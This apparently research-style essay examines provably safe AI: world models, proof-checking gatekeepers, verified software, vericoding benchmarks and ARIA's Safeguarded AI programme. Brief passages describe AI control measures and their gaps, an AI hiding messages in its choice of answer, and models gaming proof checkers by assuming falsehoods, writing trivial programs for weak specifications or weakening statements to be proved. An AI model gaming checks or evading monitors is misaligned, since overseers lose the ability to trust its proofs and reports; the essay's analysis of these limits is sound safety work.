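Suppose a delivery robot must never be moving when a pedestrian is within 1 metre. Nobody can predict where a pedestrian will walk, so the model leaves out human psychology and allows any movement at up to 2 metres per second. The robot takes one second to stop and travels at most 1 metre in that time. The gap can therefore shrink by at most 3 metres during braking, and a robot that brakes whenever someone comes within 4 metres provably meets the specification.

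The same example shows the drawbacks. On a busy pavement someone is nearly always within 4 metres, so the robot hardly moves. Planning further ahead is also difficult, because after ten seconds the pedestrian could be anywhere within 20 metres. If someone runs at 6 metres per second, the gap can shrink by 7 metres and the guarantee fails, even though the proof contains no error.

Ammann would add a monitor that compares the world with the model and switches to a safer backup controller when they differ. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, answered in the comments that monitoring would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but the proof holds only if pedestrians move no faster than 2 metres per second, and a monitor checks that condition. It must detect a runner early enough for the backup to work.

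Dickson's argument is strongest when the model must cover many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is actually safe with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee over 1,000 steps is only 37%. Raising it to 99% requires an ε of about 0.00001.

An average error rate is not enough to justify such a figure, because an AI system chooses its own steps. Suppose a world model is right about 999 plans out of 1,000 but wrongly rates one dangerous plan as safe and more profitable than the others. Someone who picks a plan at random will rarely choose it, but a system that searches for the most profitable plan always will. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews 163 works and likewise concludes that predictive accuracy alone can't establish a world model's safety.

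Dalrymple and colleagues reply more generally to objections like Dickson's. They argue that an AI system that can reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But the system needs to predict only the results of the plan it has chosen, while a verifier needs valid limits for every plan the system might propose. The system's knowledge may also be spread across billions of weights that nobody can audit. Such a system would therefore show that good predictions are possible, but not that people can write them down as a model they can check.

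Progress on building such models has been modest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its priorities but describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models with measurable error, so that a verifier could account for it. It cites early results for parts of this approach, but the complete system is still a proposal.

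Even some people who consider advanced AI extremely dangerous don't ask for proof that it is safe. The If Anyone Builds It article *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* answers "No." It says a literal proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because our beliefs about how the world works could be wrong.

### Checking the action instead of the network

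Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for formal verification. Advocates largely accept this. Ammann agrees that the weights are intractable and says guaranteed-safe AI doesn't aim to prove anything about them.

Omohundro's answer, posted under Ammann's essay, is to put a gatekeeper between the AI and the world. The AI may do any computation, but it has to submit each proposed action with a proof that the action meets the specification. The gatekeeper is a small conventional program that checks the proof and blocks the action if the check fails, so the check doesn't require trusting or understanding the AI.

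Quinn Dougherty, who works in the field, takes the same side in *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025), calling attempts to verify the learned network itself a "nonstarter". Dougherty regards Gross and colleagues' compact proofs as close to a negative result, because the computation a proof required grew almost with the cube of the model's width, even on a toy problem.

If these advocates are right, verifying ever larger networks does not bring their goal closer. A milestone such as "verify a network ten times larger" would measure progress on an approach that several leading advocates of provable safety have abandoned. VNN-COMP's results would still matter for small controllers and for the small networks that Ammann thinks a world model might contain.

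Gatekeepers have their own theoretical limit, which *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states in its title. A classic argument shows that no gatekeeper can approve every safe program and reject every unsafe one. Given any program P that does nothing forbidden, one can build a program Q that runs P and then does something forbidden. Q is safe exactly when P never finishes. A perfect gatekeeper could therefore tell whether any such P finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

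A gatekeeper can still be sound despite this, because it can reject safe programs whose safety nobody has proved. Dougherty gives the example of a program that crashes only if Goldbach's conjecture, a claim about prime numbers, is false. Proving that the program never crashes would mean settling the conjecture, but a sensible reviewer would reject such code.

A more practical concern is how much useful work a gatekeeper could approve. It could have a clear specification for chemical plant controls, but not for a business strategy or a conversation. One commenter under Ammann's essay asked what share of economically valuable work could meet the standard, and no one in the discussion gave an estimate. If the share is small, companies will have a strong incentive to use AI without the gatekeeper.

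Hatfield-Dodds also argues that developers who use the framework have to show that its world model is accurate enough, which may be just as hard as showing directly that the AI system is safe. He would rather they listed the specific threats and explained why each one is or isn't a problem. Ammann replies that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then criticise the assumptions, and a monitor can check some of them. This is a benefit, but an explicit assumption can still be false, and a proof may make people trust it too much.

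Ammann considers the framework well suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where scientists understand the system, and a poor fit for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates describe closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of near-future general AI when they argue that it is important. The complaint is fair for dangers that arise through open-ended conversation, where by Ammann's account the framework offers little. It is weaker for attacks on a power grid, which is both well understood and an important target.

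### What would a proof about DNA show?

DNA synthesis became the main test case because Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that synthesis machines would not operate without a proof of safety, and that AI would make only designs provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds responds that such a proof would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the DNA and RNA in the human body does, so they can't derive the effects of a new sequence.

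Omohundro says that Hatfield-Dodds misreads the proposal. A biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and the proof would show only that the machine can't make anything else. The 2023 wording supports Hatfield-Dodds's reading, but the narrower version is far more feasible. Its property is that any sequence the machine produces is on the list, which can be stated without any biology.

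The board makes the biological judgements when it decides which sequences belong on L, so the proof is only as useful as those judgements are sound. A scientist who designs a new sequence also has to wait for approval. If L contains short fragments, someone could order two permitted fragments and join them into a sequence the board would have rejected. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover everything a customer could assemble from past orders, and the proof would again need a world model.

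As a middle option, Ammann proposes showing that a virus can't infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, to confirm that no pair would let the virus in. This avoids simulating a whole body and errs on the side of caution, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann accepts that the check is too hard to do at present. It also covers only viral infection, whereas Dalrymple and colleagues' example of DNA screening includes toxic chemicals and other threats to health.

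The three versions differ in difficulty because each uses a different property. "Not on the list" is a problem for computer security, "cannot enter a human cell" is an unsolved problem in biology, and "harmless" has no complete definition.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

In *Provably Safe AI* (2024), Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed 14 groups of projects, including a formal model of mechanical engineering and a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. They reasoned that governments tend to act only after a disaster, so researchers should have secure designs ready. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a compact test of the whole approach and bet Ben Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that it would not succeed.

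Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 if nobody has formally verified a lock design and made at least three matching copies. If someone has, experts get until the end of 2027 to try to pick the lock. The design must be public and allow at least 1,000 different secure keys. Goldhaber later put the chance of meeting the timetable below 10%, because no relevant project had started in the first six months. At the bet's stakes, he needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even.

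A loss for Goldhaber would be only weak evidence that such a lock is impossible, since apparently few people have tried to build one. The terms of the bet are more informative, because even for a small metal object with one purpose, the two sides needed a human arbiter to decide whether the specification was adequate. As one commenter pointed out, much of the difficulty lies in defining "pick". A definition that covers thin metal tools might omit a motorised key that adjusts its own shape, and the proof would then be valid for a lock that this key opens.

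Omohundro suggests a lock design that makes the specification easier to write. In ordinary locks, the parts that sense the key's shape also check it, so a picker can feel when a pin is in the right place. If a separate part did the checking, nothing within the picker's reach would depend on the correct key. Designers would then need to prove only that no information about the key leaks out, without listing every possible picking tool.

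Goldhaber and Omohundro were more accurate about AI's mathematical ability. They reported that many researchers expected that in about two years AI would match people with PhDs at proving theorems, and it has since done so. In their optimistic scenario, AI would also quickly replace insecure software with verified versions, eliminating the world's software vulnerabilities. That hasn't happened. Dickson argued that AI would help more with finding proofs than with modelling and specification, and the poor translations in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* fit that prediction.

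### Limits that can be stated

Programmers can precisely state many properties that fall between the ACAS Xu property and "does not deceive", and these properties still restrict what a dangerous system can do. The table gives some examples.

| Type of limit | Exact statement | Harm it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent emails only addresses on an approved list | A deceptive email to an approved address |
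| Spending | The day's payments total at most $100 | A $100 payment to a fraudster |
| Information flow | For the same public input, the output is the same whatever the secret is | A leak through something the model omits, such as response time |
| Actuator range | The robot's commanded speed never exceeds 2 metres per second | A slow collision, or a motor that ignores the command |

The spending limit shows why such properties are worth having. If the software enforces it correctly, the agent can't pay out more than $100 a day, whether it is honest, mistaken or hostile, and nobody has to understand its weights or predict its plans. The wording matters, because a limit of $100 per payment would allow 1,000 payments of $99.

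*Containment Verification* (2026) develops this approach for AI agents by proving properties of the software through which a model acts. The guarantees hold whatever the model does, but they cover only what can be expressed in terms of the software's actions, their arguments and the system's state. They apply to a formal description of the software, not the running Python program, and exclude timing and hardware faults. In one experiment, a specification passed verification and the other automatic checks but left the agent unmonitored at run time.

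Restricting single actions doesn't necessarily make a whole task safe. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* reports a study of agents that handle transactions, in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to safe completion of the task. For example, an agent could cancel a customer's flight and the gatekeeper could then block the replacement booking, leaving the customer without a flight even if each decision followed the rules. The survey also found that run-time monitoring is the only method used in real products, and that its guarantees cover one step or a short series of steps.

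Information-flow limits come closest to addressing manipulation. Ammann suggests accepting an AI's answer only with a proof that it is the one correct solution. The AI can then choose only between giving that answer and declining, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing. This would work for a problem with a unique solution, such as finding the cheapest delivery route if there are no ties, but it can't work for an essay or a conversation, where many answers are acceptable and an AI could hide a message in its choice among them.

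A different approach is to state properties of the systems that an AI might attack. "Nobody gains access to this server without valid credentials" is much easier to formalise than "the AI never does anything harmful", and Tegmark and Omohundro list it among the problems worth solving first. Dougherty would concentrate on such infrastructure and treats proofs as one layer of defence. A proof can rule out attacks that exploit a difference between a program and its specification, but not attacks that exploit something the specification leaves out. For example, an AI could trick an employee into revealing a password and then log in with valid credentials, without violating the property.

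## What do proof counts and proof coverage measure in software?

Some advocates of provable safety want to prove properties of conventional software rather than neural networks, including the programs that AI systems run on and, increasingly, the programs they write. Software is better suited to proof because every instruction has an exact meaning and programmers divide the work into small parts with separate purposes. Until recently, a proof about a large program took specialists years. AI can now write such proofs in weeks, so the number of verified programs is rising fast, and that number alone has become a weaker guide to what the proofs guarantee.

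### A kernel with 200,000 lines of proof

seL4, one of the most thoroughly verified programs, is a microkernel, the innermost part of an operating system. It controls which program can use which memory, so it can confine an untrusted program, such as an AI agent, to its own compartment. In 2009 seL4's developers finished proving that the kernel's C code does what a formal specification prescribes for every input, a property called functional correctness. Later proofs show that a program cannot change data (integrity) or read it (confidentiality) without permission. On some processors an automatic tool also verifies the machine code, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

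The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C, of which the proof covers 7,500, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each verified line of code. Design, documentation, programming and verification together took about 25 person-years, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) puts verification alone at 20. Long proofs are normal in this field. The proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

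The proof covers 86% of the lines of seL4's C code. The other 1,200 lines start the kernel, and the proof also assumes that several hundred lines of assembly code are correct. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these gaps together with assumptions about the hardware, including that no device overwrites the kernel's memory. Network cards and disks can often write to memory without going through the processor, so a faulty driver could make one of them overwrite the kernel's memory. Anyone who builds a system on seL4 has to verify those drivers or leave such devices out.

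The confidentiality proof also does not rule out leaks through timing. If two programs share a processor, one may be able to work out the other's secret from how long its own memory accesses take.

Within these limits, the proof has held up very well. seL4's maintainers report no functional-correctness defects in the verified code since 2009, although they run hundreds of tests on every change and users have deployed the kernel for over a decade. The maintainers are reporting on their own product, but the code is public and one confirmed defect would refute their claim.

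### Where verified systems still fail

Outsiders have tested other verified systems and found bugs, nearly all of them outside the part that the proofs cover.

CompCert's theorem guarantees that if CompCert compiles a C program that does nothing the language leaves undefined, the resulting machine instructions have the same observable behavior as the source. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. When the same program gives different results under two compilers, at least one compiler is wrong. They reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code at some point.

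Csmith found bugs in CompCert too, but they were in unverified parts such as the front end, which reads the source code. It found errors in the middle part of every other compiler but not in CompCert's, which the developers had verified. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, after about six CPU-years of testing, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019).

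Results were less favorable for distributed systems, in which several machines keep shared data consistent. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers. Faria (2017), in the mailing-list thread *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, quotes the paper's account, which places the bugs in the specifications, the tools around the proof, and the shim layer, which connects verified code to the network and the disk. Fonseca and his co-authors found no errors in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

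A specification can require too little. MIT's lecture notes *Study of correctness of verified systems* give the example of requiring a system to carry out each request at most once. If the specification omits this requirement, a system that charges a customer twice for one order can still pass verification.

Fonseca and his co-authors contrasted the clean protocols with the many known protocol bugs in unverified systems. In the same thread, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with systems that received the same resources but used other techniques. The objection is a good one, because these studies are strong evidence that verified code has few bugs but do not show that 20 person-years of proof make software more reliable than 20 person-years of testing and review. It matters less as proofs take less effort.

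AI-written proofs seem to fail in the same places. In 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file of less than 1 GB always returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude attack lean-zip over a weekend with fuzzers, which run software on huge numbers of semi-random inputs. In 105 million runs, Claude found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

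One bug was in the code that reads ZIP headers, which the agents had proved nothing about. A 156-byte file could have a header listing several exabytes of data, and the program crashed trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in the runtime of Lean, the language of both the program and the proof. To allocate n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24. For a request of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the total is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which a 64-bit computer stores as 23, and the program may write far more than 23 bytes into the space. Every Lean program that uses byte arrays relies on this runtime, so the bug weakened the guarantees of all of them.

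### Vericoding

Vericoding means having an AI write both a program and a machine-checked proof that the program meets a formal specification. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proof writing one of the best uses of language models because a small checker rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again, so its errors do no harm. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

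*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this ability. It contains 12,504 specifications, of which 3,029 are in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 7,141 in Lean. One task is to write a function that adds two binary numbers written as lists of zeros and ones. The specification requires the result to be such a list and its value to equal the sum of the inputs' values. The model writes the program and the proof, the checker returns any errors, and on most tasks the model gets five attempts.

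Bursuc and colleagues tested nine models on 2,000 to 2,400 tasks in each language. They also had to block cheating, because a model can "prove" anything if it makes the checker assume something false.

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Best single model | At least one model, on 172 shared problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% | 96% |
| Verus/Rust | 44% | 31% | 78% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% | 44% |

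The figures in the first column partly reflect how each language divides the work, so they don't show that AI is three times as good at verifying software in Dafny as in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass much of each proof to an automatic solver, whereas in Lean the model has to supply more of the steps. Verus also requires a proof that no number outgrows the space the machine reserves for it, which Dafny doesn't need because its integers have no size limit.

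The tasks differ too. About a quarter of the Lean tasks use a feature so new that it was rare in the models' training data, and the models solved only 7.6% of these. Without these tasks, Lean's rate would be 33%. Bursuc and colleagues also excluded another 4,006 Lean tasks because their specifications were weak, and adding those would raise the rate to 36%. The last column compares versions of the same 172 problems. The languages rank in the same order there, but all three rates are far higher, so the choice of problems matters about as much as the choice of language.

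Proving that existing code meets its specification is easier than writing both the code and the proof. On 782 proof-only tasks in Dafny, the best single model's success rate rose from 68% in June 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to 89% in 2025 (Claude Opus 4.1), which cut failures by about two thirds in little more than a year. By September 2025, 96% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of several models.

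A solved task does not always prove what its author intended. Bursuc and colleagues read five successful solutions for each language and source, well over a hundred in all. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that AI had translated badly from another language. When a specification was weak, the models often wrote a trivial program that satisfied it, which counted as a correct solution even though the program was useless.

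These rates are a floor for current models, which are much stronger than those of September 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the benchmark as its main test across languages. The benchmark's tasks are small, with solutions typically under 100 lines. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* notes that most comparable benchmarks in Lean also consist of single functions with ready-made specifications. In a real project, someone first has to work out what each function should guarantee, and the functions depend on one another. The 2026 thesis therefore adds a second benchmark, Dalek Bench, in which a model completes and repairs proofs inside an existing codebase.

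### 123 libraries in a few weeks

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification start-up, announced that Claude had written proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They avoided most of the work of writing specifications by reusing tests from Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which runs fuzzers on widely used libraries. For each library, programmers have written small test programs, or entry points, that pass arbitrary data to the library's functions. A fuzzer runs such a program millions of times and reports any crash.

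According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for each entry point that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are about 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, so fuzzing could not establish this. The proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs.

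The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total length of the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as long as seL4's. Length is a poor measure of achievement, since these proofs concern a far weaker property and no person had to write them. A better measure is the hundreds of bugs Claude found that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where a bug made the theorem false, Claude sometimes repaired the library and proved the theorem for the new version, which doesn't help users who still have the old one.

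The proofs also apply to the compiled machine code, so a compiler bug of the kind that Csmith finds can't invalidate them. But they cover only a program running in a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Most phones and servers use ARM or x86 processors, for which the compiler produces different machine code. Researchers are extending the approach to these processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what its developers believe is the first published proof about an entire x86 program running under Linux, including the standard C library.

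The proofs leave out library functions that no entry point calls. There are 239 entry points for 123 libraries, or about two per library. The figure of 123 is also not a success rate, since Anthropic is publishing specifications for entry points that Claude could not prove as well. A funder would need to know how many of those there are to judge how reliable the method is.

The theorem's largest omission is whether the output is correct. A decompression library that returned only zeros would never crash, and it would satisfy the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, examines bugs that break unwritten rules about how software should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. For example, if a web server shows one customer another customer's invoice, nothing crashes, and a proof that the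 server never crashes remains valid.

Anthropic and Theorem also proved two results that do constrain output. Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter follows a formal description of Python's behaviour. The proof can't show that this description is correct, so the researchers tested it by running more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed 99.95% of the time, and the roughly 850 programs that gave different results were all known edge cases.

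### How much does a proof constrain?

Proof coverage is how much of a system its proved properties constrain. The easiest way to measure it is to count lines of code. seL4's coverage is 86% by this measure, but a line count doesn't show how tightly a proof constrains the code it covers.

Mutation testing comes closer to measuring how well a specification catches mistakes. Testers make a deliberate mistake in the program, creating a "mutant", and check whether the mutant still meets the specification. If it does, the specification misses that mistake. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail to meet the specification.

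Suppose a programmer is choosing among three specifications for verifying a sorting routine. The weakest requires only that the output is in ascending order. A stricter one adds that the output is as long as the input. The strictest requires that the output is in ascending order and contains each value exactly as many times as the input does.

| Mutant | Ordered | Ordered, same length | Ordered, same values |
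|---|---|---|---|
| Returns an empty list | meets it | fails | fails |
| Leaves out repeated values | meets it | fails | fails |
| Replaces every value with the smallest | meets it | meets it | fails |
| Sorts in descending order | fails | fails | fails |
| Returns the input unchanged | fails | fails | fails |
| **Mutation score** | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A correct routine satisfies all three specifications, and proving that it meets any one of them adds one to the number of verified programs. But a proof of only the weakest specification gives a nearly worthless guarantee, even if it covers every line of the routine.

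The same test exposes the limits of larger proofs. lean-zip's theorem that decompression undoes compression would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged, so that nothing got smaller. lean-zip also includes theorems about individual steps of compression. For the 123 libraries, any mutant that gives wrong answers without crashing meets the specification. CompCert and seL4 would do much better, because their specifications describe what the program should do, not just one thing it should avoid.

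A mutation score also has weaknesses. Some mutants aren't faulty. In many sorting routines, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal" doesn't affect the result of sorting a list of whole numbers, so no specification should reject it. A failed proof doesn't show that a mutant violates the property, so testers need an input on which it does. The score also depends on which mistakes testers think of. All three sorting specifications accept a routine that takes a year to finish, but their scores don't reflect this because the table contains no slow mutant.

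Mutating the program also does not reliably reveal a specification that is true only because its conditions never arise. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe an AI that had to formalise a deliberately false statement, that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The AI declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the formal statement has no cases to check and is provable. A simple safeguard is to require at least one example that meets the conditions.

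Tolmach and Klaus stress how hard specification is. They have a reason to, since they work for a company that sells verification, but the studies they cite support them. In one study, an AI agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. The checker accepted 89.5% as well-formed, but only 60.5% had the intended meaning. Tolmach and Klaus also warn that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it has to prove when the code has a bug. A programme that pays for the number of proofs would give its contractors the same incentive.

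Proof counts were more informative when proofs took experts years of work. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people could assume CompCert and seL4 had meaningful specifications because experts had staked years of work and their reputations on them, and reviewers had examined the results closely. AI has removed that filter by multiplying the amount of "formally verified" software, perhaps a thousandfold by Keles's estimate. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase and instead state which properties of which system have been proved.

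A recent case shows why the wording matters. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify the correctness of all core components of SP1 Hypercube, a virtual machine that produces proofs that it ran a program correctly. Gunton, writing for the Ethereum Foundation, found that the work had established strong security properties for some parts of the system. The work also had known limitations, and reviewers later found previously unknown gaps.

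### Verified code in place of networks

Tegmark, who co-authored the vericoding benchmark, wants to use vericoding to carry out a plan he proposed with Omohundro, in which neural networks discover algorithms and are then replaced by verified code. In a talk about the benchmark, he compared such a network to an expert who invents a better way to fly a rocket to the space station. We would ask the expert for a program and verify it rather than let the expert fly the rocket.

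The proposal depends on how much of a network's ability can be rewritten in this way. Tegmark conjectures that the share grows with intelligence. Cats can't write programs, people can turn a modest part of what they know into code, and a system close to superintelligence should be able to convert much more. If he is right, the method would work best on the systems that are most dangerous to deploy directly.

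For some tasks, replacing a neural network with an ordinary program is clearly right. Gross and colleagues' small transformers, trained to find the largest of four numbers, still make occasional mistakes, while a one-line program for the same task is always correct, runs faster and takes almost no effort to verify. Navigation, scheduling and control often have exact algorithms too, and these should replace networks where they can.

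Other tasks have no known algorithm of that kind. Programmers spent decades writing explicit rules for recognising objects and translating languages, but learned networks eventually did better. Human abilities also give us reason to doubt the conjecture, since nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face but nobody can write down how in enough detail for a computer to do it equally well. The ability to express a skill as a short program may not improve as fast as the skill itself. Tegmark can answer that a more intelligent system would understand its own workings better than people understand theirs, but he offers no measurements, and a comparison between cats and people is weak evidence for a trend.

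There may also be no short program to find. A network is already a program that multiplies its inputs by billions of stored numbers, and copying those numbers into Python would not make it easier to verify. Rewriting helps only if the result is much simpler than the network, as it is for arithmetic. But knowledge of a language may consist largely of millions of separate facts about how people use words, and a program that contained them all might be nearly as large and hard to understand as the network.

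Even a successful rewrite would need a specification. Keles compares software to a car. A database is like the engine, because engineers can define its function clearly, while a user interface is like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. Pedestrian recognition has a similar problem, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. An AI might extract excellent code for the task and prove that the code never crashes and always answers within a tenth of a second, but the code could still fail to detect someone crossing the road.

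## How have research programmes set milestones for proofs?

A funder that pays for proofs has to decide in advance which ones would count as success. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs Safeguarded AI, a £59m programme that began in 2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA asked for demonstrations on useful systems rather than a set number of verified properties, and it has since changed which systems it wants to see.

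### The original targets

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the first plan. David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, was also the lead author of the guaranteed-safe-AI framework, and the plan followed the same design, in which a gatekeeper would let an AI system operate only with proof that its risk is below an agreed limit.

ARIA wanted its programme to end with a proof of concept in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. The AI system had to improve on both the performance and robustness of existing operations, in a domain where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. Work in each of three technical areas also had to refute an objection.

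| Area | Objection | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify safety in the real world | A tool with which experts who aren't mathematicians can model and specify their own systems |
| Machine learning | AI that provably meets such a specification would not be competitive | A learned controller, tested in simulation, that has a proven limit on risk and outperforms uncertified ones |
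| Applications | Nobody would use such systems | An organisation that runs one in production |

The performance requirement rules out a grid controller that never does anything, which might be easy to prove safe but would not outperform the current operators.

Dalrymple also gave an example of a specification that a gatekeeper might enforce:

P(the AI's control harms someone who would be unharmed if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴.

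Comparing the AI's actions with doing nothing avoids blaming it for accidents that would have happened anyway, but the result depends on what "doing nothing" means. If the grid has no other controller, doing nothing causes a blackout for everyone, so a blackout under the AI's control would never count as harm the AI caused. To avoid this, the comparison would have to be with the existing operators. The risk limit also needs a time period, since a risk of 10⁻⁴ per day adds up to about 3.6% per year.

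Dalrymple required a suitable domain to offer the same problem at several sizes, but did not specify the sizes. The smallest would be almost trivial, a middle size would be useful but routine for existing methods, and solving the largest would change the industry. This scale is a better measure than the number of parameters in a network because it ties size to difficulty and practical value.

### Who would mark the results

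ARIA planned to judge the theorists' success partly by how much they built on one another's work and partly by subjective review. It would judge the software platform against requirements drawn up with the theorists, and the user interface by its users' reviews.

For machine learning, the application teams would write the benchmarks and a different team would try to meet them. This separation is a useful safeguard that VNN-COMP lacks, because its entrants propose many of the benchmarks.

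ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals published that April, added dates. The theorists were to deliver a full definition of their modelling and proof language in September 2026. ARIA would narrow the applications to two to four areas in July 2026, and the teams in those areas would deliver usable products or real pilots by the end of 2027. Such dates are easy to check, but a document delivered on time may still be poor. In September 2026 ARIA's *Funded projects* page still described the language definition as an intended output, although it may have been out of date.

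The same call set a more demanding test for the machine-learning track, for which ARIA planned to give £18m to a single non-profit organisation. Applicants had to propose a quantitative metric for each of four objectives, measure how well off-the-shelf tools already did, and forecast each metric over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. Under ARIA's follow-up call, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the winner would then agree final milestones with ARIA and report against them.

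The forecast matters because a team can meet a target without contributing much. Suppose existing models can prove 20% of a set of test problems, and two years later the team's system proves 70%. If a general-purpose model released in the meantime proves 65%, the programme has added only 5 of the 50 percentage points gained.

### Why ARIA stopped the machine-learning track

ARIA never awarded the £18m. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the track was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's help. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, and ARIA's managers agreed to stop the selection.

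The track's closure shows how quickly a milestone based on AI's abilities can become obsolete. It is not evidence that a team would have missed the milestones, because the track ended before anyone had agreed on them.

Later events support part of Dalrymple's forecast. By October 2026, Claude had written proofs about 123 software libraries without any contribution from the cancelled track. But besides finding proofs, the track was meant to produce auditable models of the real world and controllers that are easy to verify, and there is much less evidence that general-purpose AI models have produced those.

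ARIA then cancelled the next phase of applications in physical systems. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, that phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but says that progress in AI has proved this false. Existing projects could finish, including one in which researchers had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. Because the cancelled phase was supposed to put safeguarded controllers into service, the objection that nobody would use them remains untested.

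ARIA says it shifted its focus to software because AI-assisted hacking has made software security urgent. A sceptic could say that it retreated from the hardest part of its plan, specifying safety in the physical world, to a field where formal methods already had a record of success. Both can be true. The change makes the programme more likely to produce a useful result, but that result would be weaker evidence for the original idea.

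### Scope and scale

Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* defines success as "credible proof points", meaning demonstrations on important systems and a set of tools that makes them possible. The plan has no target for the number of proofs, verified systems or lines of code. Its main numerical threshold is that the chosen application should address a problem where mature deployment could bring benefits of hundreds of millions of pounds a year.

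Ammann describes progress along two axes, scope and scale. Scope is the kinds of systems researchers can model and verify. It grows as they move from exact to probabilistic models, from single programs to many running at once, and from pure software to machines with physical parts and learned components. Scale is how close a verified product is to real use. It ranges from toy examples through components and whole systems to software that survives updates and attacks.

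Some of the field's results show that the two can advance separately:

| Result | Scope | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Conventional software | An operating-system kernel that users have deployed for over a decade |
| Proofs about 123 libraries | Single-threaded software | Real libraries, but on a mathematical model of a processor that most phones and servers don't use |
| ARCH-COMP's pole on a cart | A neural network and continuous motion | A small simulated problem |

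Counting proofs would hide these differences. But the axes have no units, and nobody has said how much added scope would make up for a given loss of scale. A programme could therefore report progress on one axis regardless of its results on the other.

Ammann also plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious. This is sensible because AI is improving so fast that a target set in 2024 might be trivial by 2026. But a funder who can revise a target after seeing the results may never record a failure. To avoid this, ARIA would have to write down each new target before the work begins and publish the outcome even if the target has since changed.

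### Six weeks to build, one to attack

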